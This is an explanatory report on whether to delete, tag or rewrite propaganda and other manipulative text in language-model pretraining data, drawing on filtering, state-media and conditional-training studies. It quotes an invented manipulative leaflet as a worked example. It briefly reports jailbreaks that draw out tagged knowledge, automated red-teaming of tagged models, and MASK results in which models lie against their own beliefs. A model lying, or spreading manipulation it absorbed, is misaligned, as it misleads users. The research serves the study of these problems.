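# Tagging or rewriting manipulative documents instead of deleting them from pretraining data

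## Four things to do with a manipulative document

Developers train large language models on text from the open web, which includes propaganda, slanted news and other writing meant to manipulate readers. A manipulative document tries to change beliefs or behaviour by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. Its claims may well be true. An accurate story about one crime, for example, can manipulate readers if it is told at the right moment. A developer who finds such a document in the training data can delete it, keep it as it is, tag it with a short string that identifies it, or have another model rewrite it. Deletion is the familiar remedy for unwanted text. The argument for tagging and rewriting is that a model may handle manipulation better if it was trained on some suitably marked examples than if it was trained on none.

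### From web pages to a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the average loss. Trillions of tokens later, the model is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the way it began. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The pretraining loss has no term for whether text is true, so a sentence from an encyclopedia and one from a smear campaign change the weights by the same rule.

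State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in FineWeb, a public web corpus, in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). FineWeb holds more than 15 trillion tokens of English, too many for people to read, so programs do the sorting. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical routine, which the Latvian company Tilde used for its 30-billion-parameter model of European languages. Tilde dropped whole websites by address, cut repeated lines, removed documents with under 50 words or too many capital letters, and replaced phone numbers and e-mail addresses with invented ones.

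Many developers add a classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples to give each document a score. The developer picks a threshold and discards documents that fall on the wrong side of it. A stricter threshold removes more bad text but also more good text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of filter, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned sites and "quality" classifiers that favour text resembling a trusted source. A text's quality is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A classifier modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences in their sample but kept about nine-tenths of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Well-edited propaganda would presumably get through even more easily.

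Few of these filters look for manipulation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of specific harms to future training runs. So by default, manipulative documents mostly stay in the data unchanged.

### One passage, several versions

Take an invented leaflet about an invented dam. Kept as it is, the model trains on this:

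> They don't want you to know that the Lorvan dam is cracking. They have silenced every honest engineer. While the traitors in the capital count their bribes, your children sleep below that wall. Refuse the water levy now, before it is too late.

The tagged version is the same text with a few words in front, such as "Partisan leaflet, claims unchecked". Training on text with such tags is called conditional training. The model learns a separate distribution of text for each tag, and the developer can later request text from one distribution and avoid the others.

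Neutral rewriting restates the passage in plain, encyclopedic prose and adds no comment:

> The Lorvan dam has cracks. The authorities have silenced the engineers who reported them, and officials in the capital have accepted bribes. Families live below the dam. Some residents refuse to pay the water levy.

Critical rewriting explains what is wrong with the original:

> The writer of a leaflet alleges that the Lorvan dam is cracking and that the government has silenced every honest engineer, but names no engineer and cites no inspection. A line about sleeping children stirs up fear instead of offering evidence, and a deadline discourages readers from checking the claims.

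A model can learn three things from the leaflet. It can learn the claims about the cracks, the silenced engineers and the bribes. It can learn the style of writing, with its unnamed "they", traitors, threatened children and deadline. It can also learn that people write this way, which it needs to know to recognise such a leaflet and warn a user about it. The options treat these three things differently, at least in intention.

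| Option | Claims | Manner of writing | Fact that people write this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Keep as it is | Keep | Keep | Keep, unexplained |
| Tag | Keep, tied to the tag | Keep, tied to the tag | Keep, with a label |
| Neutral rewriting | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| Critical rewriting | Keep as disputed allegations | Remove, apart from quotations | Keep, with an explanation |

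The neutral rewrite turns an accusation into reference prose and removes the features that might have made a reader suspicious, so it is less mild than it looks. A more careful rewriter would attribute the claims to the leaflet's writer. Critical rewriting has a different risk, because the rewriting model has to judge the claims. If the dam really is cracking, a rewrite that dismisses the warning teaches a falsehood. The version above avoids this only because it criticises what anyone can see on the page. Tagging preserves the whole document, so it works only if the trained model keeps associating the document's claims and manipulative style with the tag.

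### The case for deletion

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) argue for deleting harmful documents rather than tagging them. A model cannot repeat what it never learned, whereas conditional training on tagged documents still teaches the harmful material, which a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round safety training) may bring out. At Anthropic, they scored pretraining documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The model's advantage over guessing therefore fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which is the 33% reduction they report. General knowledge, prose and code showed no significant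 drop.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a larger effect with a blunter filter. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms collected from papers related to biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining set. A weaker filter sent some of these documents to a classifier for a second check. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models scored at chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing the options. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But when the prompt contained the relevant passage, the filtered models used it without trouble.

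Later work supports the same conclusion. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also trained the model against such text at intervals during pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The evidence for deletion is strong for weapons knowledge in models whose weights anyone can download.

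Bergmanis and colleagues at Tilde used deletion to keep propaganda out of their training data. They blocked sites under EU sanctions, which they regard as a legal duty, then sorted the remaining Russian-language text into 200 topic clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of Russian documents. They had serious reasons. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine, so text about the war from inside Russia leans heavily one way, largely regardless of what people there think. They also cite the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data, and an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses. But a topic filter removes Russian criticism of the war along with the propaganda, and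 Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They trained no unfiltered model for comparison and ran no test of political bias, so their work shows that a developer can delete propaganda at scale but not how the deletion affects a model.

### Why a style is harder to delete than a recipe

The weapons results may not carry over. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works on propensities such as toxicity, partly because training on safe text alone raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model complies with) in experiments by Maini and colleagues. They suspect the difference is that scientific knowledge consists of exact facts found in a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any exact facts.

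In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also used medicine as the unwanted subject, and deleted either whole documents or single tokens from the training data. Their largest token-filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because medical words had become unfamiliar, and a model can learn to refuse what is unfamiliar. A model can't use unfamiliar words to recognize toxic text in the same way, because those words also occur in harmless text.

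Persuasive style looks like the toxic case, perhaps an extreme one. "Traitors", "your children" and "before it is too late" appear in novels, sermons, adverts and history books, so a model that never saw the leaflet would still learn the elements of that style. The claim about the Lorvan dam is closer to the weapons case, because it might appear only in leaflets. Deletion should therefore work better on claims than on style, though it will be hard to completely remove a claim that a campaign has copied onto hundreds of sites and journalists have quoted to refute.

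Developers can tag even hazardous knowledge instead of deleting it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions after that token and refuse them without it. In a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while a general-knowledge average fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the tagged answers reduced hazardous accuracy to 1.9%, but it also reduced general knowledge to 47.9% because the model refused harmless questions too. The tag alone did not produce these results. The method also assumes that the developer keeps the weights private, so it addresses a different threat from the one O'Brien and colleagues considered.

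### What filters remove by mistake

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and lists cost, errors and damage to the dataset among the difficulties of filtering. The errors affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of web pages and measured which mentions of named people were removed. A widely used list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One toxicity classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men.

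Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. The pattern depends on the filter, since a list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Two annotators then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The annotators were linguistics students and the sample was weighted towards disputed cases, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate across the web.

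Their notes on politics are more relevant to manipulation. They marked 54 sentences as worth keeping for expressing a political viewpoint and 17 as worth removing for slanted framing. Readers often disagree about whether something is propaganda or opinion, and any filter for manipulation will have to make that distinction millions of times.

Tagging and rewriting, like deletion, need a classifier, and its mistakes affect them too. A wrongly tagged page at least stays in the corpus. But if the classifier repeatedly tags pages about transgender people as manipulative, the model learns that association, which deletion would not have taught it.

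### Measuring style and honesty

Style here means how often a model uses loaded words, appeals to fear, attacks on someone's reputation and similar devices when nobody has asked it for propaganda. One way to measure this is to have models write ordinary articles and run a propaganda detector on them. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), such a detector flagged none of the ordinary articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 14.4% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1 and 24.5% of those by Mistral 3. Counting separate techniques gives more detail, but the tools for doing so are not very accurate. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, out of 100) of 41.8 over all its decisions and only 23.7 when every technique counts equally. It is therefore safer to compare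 two models using the same tool than to trust the count for either one.

A model is honest when its statements match the beliefs it otherwise reports, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which follows the MASK benchmark of more than 1,500 test cases. The tester first elicits the model's belief, then puts the model in a situation that rewards lying and checks whether it contradicts itself, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes. The benchmark scores accuracy, meaning whether the belief is true, separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 86.46% for accuracy but 68.99% for honesty. Across the 27 models in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training, but scaling up did not stop models from lying.

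A model has internalized the leaflet's story of the cracking dam if it treats the story as true when it answers related questions. If it then repeats the story sincerely, it is honest but wrong. Questions about the dam would reveal that error, but a MASK-style test wouldn't. A MASK-style test could show whether training on a lot of manipulative writing makes a model more willing to mislead people about things it has right.

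## State media in web corpora: what deletion would remove

State media are a convenient test of deletion because anyone can look up who publishes them and block the sites by address, as Tilde did with sanctioned Russian sites. In an audit from October 2026, Li and colleagues measured the amount of state media in FineWeb and in FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. By their figures, blocking state media would remove about one page in 550 from the English data but about one in ten from the Uyghur data.

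### Matching pages to outlets

The list of outlets came from State Media Monitor, a database that tracks state and public media around the world. Its *The State Media Matrix* sorts outlets into seven types by who funds them, who owns them and appoints their boards, and who decides what they cover. Li and colleagues merged the seven types into two groups. The "controlled" group contains outlets under full state control, plus public and private outlets whose coverage a government directs. The "independent" group contains the other four types, from public broadcasters like the BBC to outlets that a state funds and manages but does not edit.

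A language model then proposed a web address for each newspaper, station and news agency on the list, and the researchers checked every address by hand. The final list had 640 outlets and 1,183 addresses. Extracting every page in the two corpora whose domain matched one of these addresses produced 118 million articles from 136 countries. Many are repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Counting each URL once reduces the 79 million English articles to 21 million, so a model trained on the whole corpus would see each one almost four times on average.

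### Why the controlled share rose

State media's share of English pages peaked at about 0.6% in early 2017 and had fallen to 0.19% by 2025. From 2013 to 2025, controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, mostly because independent state outlets declined. Multiplying the two shares gives controlled outlets roughly 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

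The controlled share jumped twice. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The controlled share then rose from 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the first of 2024, and reached 93% by mid-2025. During this second jump, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues think the independent publishers had blocked the crawlers.

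A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site each crawler may not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl, the web archive behind FineWeb, respects the file. A publisher who bars its crawler, CCBot, therefore mostly disappears from later versions of the corpus. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable figure had been 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites restricted CCBot, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites barred any given crawler.

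Their two groups are not the same as independent and controlled state media, so this is only supporting evidence. Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a corpus of Common Crawl news articles, warns of a similar skew from late 2023 onward, also without claiming proof. The BBC, at least, fits the explanation, since it blocks every AI crawler in the analysis reported in Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. Common Crawl is a poor source for finding such blocks. In a sample of Slovak sites in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 2.94% of the sites on a list drawn from Common Crawl had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of the sites missing from that list.

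So independent publishers have already removed many of their own pages from the corpus. If a developer also removes the controlled outlets, the English corpus will contain almost no state or public media. If the developer removes nothing, it will contain about sixteen controlled pages for every independent one. To restore the 2013 balance, the developer would have to obtain independent pages some other way, perhaps by paying for them.

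### The cost in smaller languages

Deleting 0.18% of English pages loses little data, whatever it achieves. The same rule causes a much greater loss in languages with little text online. The last two columns below are products of the audit's percentages. The final column assumes that the developer also removes state outlets that have no label, as a cautious developer might.

| Language | Pages in corpus | From state media | Controlled share of those | Loss if controlled outlets go | Loss if unlabelled outlets go too |
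|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% | 17.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| English, mid-2025 crawl | 197 million | 0.19% | 93.1% | 0.18% | 0.18% |

The narrower rule would remove about 17,000 Uyghur pages from an already tiny collection. None of the Uyghur state media pages come from an outlet labeled independent, so a developer who keeps only independent state media would keep none of them. Belarusian would lose about 98,000 pages, and Serbian in Latin script about 39,000. Scottish Gaelic gets 6.4% of its pages from state media but would lose none of them, because they all come from independent outlets.

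Page counts may understate the damage. Web text in small languages is often poor, and news articles have at least been through an editor, so the lost pages could be among the better examples of the written language. Li and colleagues did not train models on the corpus with and without these pages, so the effect of a 10% cut on a model's Uyghur is unknown. In the Russian row, blocking controlled outlets would remove under 1% of pages, while Tilde's topic filter removed about 5% of its Russian documents. The corpora differ, but most of what Tilde filtered out seems to have come from sites other than controlled outlets.

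### Most copies are somewhere else

The best evidence on that point comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for copies of 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media. They searched about 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another training set built from Common Crawl.

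To compare two documents, they counted every run of five consecutive words in each and computed the cosine similarity of the counts. The similarity is 0 when the documents share no runs and 1 when both contain the same runs in the same proportions. They treated a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

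Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, so blocking outlets would miss roughly seven in eight of them. Matching by text catches more, but it needs a reference collection of propaganda and would also flag a page that quotes a script at length to criticise it. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, so deleting every match would concentrate the loss in subjects where a model most needs a range of views.

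Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. Each OpenAI and Anthropic model they tested completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the corpus, which suggests that the state's wording was in their training data.

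### What the articles did to a model

Waight and colleagues then ran a training experiment. They took Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, with state-coordinated text excluded

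Each version then received the same post-training on English instructions and answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than one from a model not trained on the Chinese documents. If the extra training had no effect, the share of answers judged more favourable would be 50%.

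After only 6,400 scripted articles it was almost 80%. The other two sets also pushed answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without Chinese documents and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The one trained on unscripted news answered that China is not an autocracy and has a hybrid system.

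This evidence is unusually direct because the text was actual propaganda, not toxic or unsafe writing used as a proxy. The most informative comparison is with matched news, which covered similar events, so topic alone cannot explain the extra slant. The model had learned a position, and ordinary post-training in English did not remove it. The set of ordinary web pages comes closest to a deletion experiment, and it suggests that replacing propaganda with other text reduces the slant without eliminating it.

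The size of the effect probably won't carry over to a large model trained from scratch. Text that comes late in training influences a model more, and the scripted articles came last in this experiment. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely it imitates commercial training. They measured favourability, not style or honesty, and nobody checked whether the models had started to write like party newspapers on other subjects.

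Commercial models show the pattern we would expect if the same thing had happened to them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions in Chinese with its answers to the same questions in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to governments where the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own has other possible explanations.

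They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and works in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Uyghur seems to fit this description. The languages in the table above that deletion would hurt most may therefore also be those in which leaving the text untouched does the most harm. This overlap is probably the best argument for trying a tag or a rewrite.

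Deletion also does nothing about text that a model is given after training. Li and colleagues gave four models 720 questions about disputed territories, along with state media articles retrieved for each question. The articles made the models' English answers agree with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 setups and more often in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia pages improved agreement in 7 of 8 setups. A model pretrained without state media would still get such articles from searches, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models readily used whatever was in the prompt.

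### A label can change after training

Tagging state media pages "controlled" or "independent" instead of deleting them can go wrong when a publisher's classification changes. The U.S. Agency for Global Media runs Voice of America and funds separate broadcasters such as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor classed the agency as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled from 2025.

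The reclassification followed a March 2025 executive order to shrink the agency, the appointment of politically aligned managers, frozen grants and mass administrative leave, according to the June 2026 version of State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)*. In the October version, State Media Monitor instead bases the 2026 label on reported interference in Voice of America's coverage, such as pressure on its Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. It also restricts the label to the federal broadcasters and calls for separate assessments of broadcasters that the agency only funds. Li and colleagues had labelled both groups as controlled.

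The United States has 15.7 million pages in the English data, more than any other country, and 58.3% of them count as controlled under the 2025 labels, compared with none under the 2024 labels. The change affects about 9.2 million pages, more than all of Russia's. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so a Voice of America report from 2016 counts as controlled even though the outlet was still labeled independent in 2024. Their main trend also appears with the 2022 labels, under which the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

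A researcher can rerun a table with new labels in an afternoon, but a developer who corrects a tag after training has to train the model again, because the tag's meaning is already built into the weights. A wrong tag also affects more than the pages it is attached to. If millions of older Voice of America articles are tagged "controlled", they help define what controlled media sound like, and the model gets a less clear idea of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

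Tagging each page with the outlet's status in the year of publication would help, and Li and colleagues plan to apply historical labels to their data. But State Media Monitor began monitoring in 2021, and the corpus goes back to 2013. Even a correctly dated label can be disputed. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes that critics had often questioned the independence of the agency's outlets, partly because they had to carry government editorials, though it also points to the editorial systems that set them apart from state-controlled media. A safer tag might record only fixed facts, such as the date and the publisher's name. Using web addresses as tags in training roughly does this.

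### One outlet, many kinds of article

A developer could not tell from even a perfect outlet label whether a particular document is manipulative. State Media Monitor assesses outlets' funding, appointments and editorial control. Its *2025 State Media Study* (2025) describes state-controlled outlets as "functioning as propaganda arms", but this is a judgement about the institutions and doesn't establish how any one article affects its readers.

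The category is also very broad. *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2025) lists 512 of the 606 outlets surveyed as captured or controlled. Al Jazeera has the same label as Xinhua. Li and colleagues' sample articles include an Azerbaijani item on how bees make honey, a Qatari report on an FA Cup draw and a South African notice of a singer's new album, all from countries whose state media they class as entirely controlled. A model trained on the honey article mostly learns about honey, even though governments do use light content to attract an audience for their political messages.

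The label also leaves out private media that no government controls, however partisan, and copies of Chinese scripts on ordinary websites. In an announcement from Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), one of the researchers warned that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A tag for the outlet could restore that link only where the outlet's name is still on the page.

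The label indicates little about an article's content. Li and colleagues compared coverage of Crimea by Russian and Ukrainian outlets, all labeled state-controlled. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. Tagging both sets of articles "state-controlled" would not help the model tell them apart.

Wording does not reliably identify propaganda. Li and colleagues used a language model to compare Russian and Ukrainian outlets' English coverage without country names. According to the model's comparison, Russian outlets described the Kerch Strait Bridge through technical specifications and construction milestones, while Ukrainian outlets described it as a link to "illegally-annexed" territory. A propaganda detector that looks for loaded words would be more likely to flag the Ukrainian article. Yet a report containing only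 spans, tonnages and completion dates can present Russian rule over Crimea as settled without loaded words.

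## Marking text as good or bad: conditional training

A tag that names the outlet is the same for an item about honey as for one about Crimea. A developer can instead score each passage and tag it with the result. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using two tags, good and bad, and compared it with deletion and three other methods. Their experiment is the basis for later work on tagging, but it is now dated and was small. Their model had 124 million parameters, less than half a percent as many as Tilde's, and they trained it on 3.32 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of FineWeb. They tested the methods on insults, personal data and untidy code, all of which are easier to recognise than manipulation.

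### From control codes to two tokens

The method goes back to CTRL (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a 1.63-billion-parameter language model trained at Salesforce. Each training sequence began with a "control code" taken from structure the text already had, such as the name of a Reddit forum, the star rating of a product review or a web address. The user could then choose a code to control what the model generated. Given the words "A knife", it produced a horror story after one code and a satisfied customer's review after another. CTRL learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x).

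Korbak and colleagues used the code to record a judgement about the text. Their version of conditional training has six steps:

1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. Score each segment automatically. A higher score R means that people would be happier for a model to write it.
3. Compare the score with a fixed threshold t.
4. Put a special "good" token in front of the segment if R is at least t, and a "bad" token if it is lower.
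5. Train as usual, so that the model learns to predict every token in turn, including the tags.
6. To generate text, start the model after a good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero.

Suppose a local news page quotes the leaflet about the Lorvan dam. A classifier gives each sentence a probability of being manipulative, R is minus that probability, and t is −0.5. With invented scores, the page might come out like this:

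| Sentence | Score R | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The reservoir supplies 40,000 homes. | −0.02 | Good |
| "They have silenced every honest engineer." | −0.81 | Bad |
| "Refuse the water levy now, before it is too late." | −0.93 | Bad |
| Payment of the levy is due in March. | −0.04 | Good |

For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and tags c₁ to cₙ, training maximises

L(x) = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

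where π is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. This is the ordinary pretraining objective applied to tagged text. It breaks down into two terms for each segment. One is the log probability of the tag given everything before it, which teaches the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The other is the log probability of the segment given its tag and everything before it, which teaches the model to write the kind of sentence the tag calls for.

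Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes alignment as Bayesian inference: the developer starts with a distribution over text and conditions it on evidence about what people prefer. Here the evidence is the good token, and Bayes' rule gives

p(x | good) = p(good | x) · p(x) / p(good)

The classifier either passes a segment or doesn't, so p(good | x) is 1 or 0. If we ignore context, a perfectly trained model given the good tag would write the original mix of text with everything below the threshold removed. Training on data with those segments deleted would aim at the same distribution. Any advantage of tagging over deletion must come from what an imperfect model learns from the bad text during training.

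### What the experiment found

Korbak and colleagues trained every model from scratch, using the architecture of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2. For toxicity, the comment classifier Detoxify scored each sentence of 1.95 million documents. For personal information, a program counted names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character. For code style, another program counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, in 1.5 million files.

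The thresholds were strict. A segment got the bad token if it contained even one detected item of personal data or one style violation. The toxicity threshold was 0.00056, which is apparently the classifier's probability that a sentence is toxic, so many harmless sentences probably got the bad token too.

The table below lists the methods they compared and each method's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned each model on these tasks after pretraining. A model with random initial weights scored 53.4.

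| Method | What happens to low-scoring text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The model learns it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | The model learns it after a bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | The developer drops the whole document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Training pushes its probability down | 68.8 | 72.9 |
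| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below what the model predicted | 66.0 | 72.7 |

The alignment scores come from 4,096 samples generated by each model. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a roughly thirteenfold reduction. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style.

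The gap between conditional training and filtering is small on GLUE and within the noise on toxicity. Korbak and colleagues found a clearer difference when they estimated how far each model's distribution of text lay from that of GPT-3, a much more capable OpenAI model. On personal data and code, filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method did. They point out that this measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. But filtering did better than conditional training on a test of writing working programs.

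Two features of the design make tagging and deletion harder to compare. Korbak and colleagues tagged sentences but deleted whole documents, so part of the advantage of tagging may come from working on smaller pieces of text. They also scored the finished models with the same programs that had labelled the training data, so a model could do well by avoiding only what those programs detect. This is a minor worry for insults, but a manipulation classifier would miss a lot in the training data, and it would miss the same kinds of manipulation when scoring the model.

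They then attacked the models. Starting from a pool of hand-written prompts, they scored how bad each model's replies were, picked four prompts, favoring those that drew worse replies, and had another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, write 20 similar ones. They repeated this for ten rounds. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary models' scores. However, the scores were still rising in the tenth round, so the attack had not reached its limit.

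Averages across prompts don't show how a model responds to the worst ones. For toxicity, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced replies with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. For personal data, the conditionally trained model did worse than the ordinary one, with the worst prompt scoring 0.058 compared with 0.036. That prompt was a list of e-mail addresses, which the model continued despite the good token at the start.

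### Tagging from the start or only at the end

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus is inconvenient, so a developer might prefer to pretrain normally and introduce the tags later. Korbak and colleagues tested this by training models on ordinary text for 50% or 90% of their training and on tagged text for the remainder. On personal data, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tagging throughout, 0.0018 with tagging in the second half, and 0.0023 with tagging in the last tenth. After one round of attacks, a model with late tags leaked as much personal data as the fully tagged model did after ten. Late tagging also did clearly worse on toxicity.

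The late-tagging runs were at a disadvantage because adding two new tokens to a finished vocabulary disrupts a model, and the disruption lasted for about 100 million tokens, roughly a third of the shorter run. But a tenth of the training tokens is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, a more common way to apply human feedback, but could not get competitive results from it. So they showed that early tags beat late tags in a small model, but not that early tags beat modern post-training. Still, the result fits Waight and colleagues' finding that ordinary post-training did not remove the slant a model learned from scripted Chinese news.

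A drawback of tagging everything is that ordinary text, which has no good or bad tokens, then differs slightly from the text the model was trained on. Korbak and colleagues noticed this when they compared their models with GPT-3, whose output has no tags. They left the tags off a random 1% of segments, which made their models match GPT-3 slightly better and did almost no harm to alignment. They conjecture that the models needed some training on untagged text. They also mention that Google reduced toxicity in its PaLM 2 model with good results by tagging only a fraction of the data. Developers can also finish training with a cooldown phase on untagged text, as they have done with web-address tags.

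### Tests with larger models

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested toxicity tags at about the same time, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. They wrote the tags in plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They scored passages of 2,000 tokens and tagged 90% of those with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more and 90% of those below 0.1. They tagged nothing in between, so about 65% of the data stayed unchanged. Leaving the middle range untagged would suit manipulation well, since so many texts are borderline.

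Their comparison with filtering was also fairer. They replaced the 4.14% of passages that scored 0.5 or more with the same number of non-toxic ones, so both methods worked on passages of the same size and neither model had less text. Then they gave each model about 100,000 opening lines, generated 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. The last column of the table shows how well each model recognises offensive text, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

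| 8.3-billion-parameter model | Toxic at least once in 25 tries | Recognising offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 35% | 54.7 |
| Filtered | 28% | 61.0 |
| Tagged, no tag in the prompt | 30% | 61.7 |
| Tagged, non-toxic tag in the prompt | 11% | Not tested |

Almost all of the benefit came from using the good tag at generation time. Without it, the tagged model was slightly more toxic than the filtered one. A developer who adopts tags therefore has to include the good tag in every conversation, or train the finished assistant to behave as if it were there.

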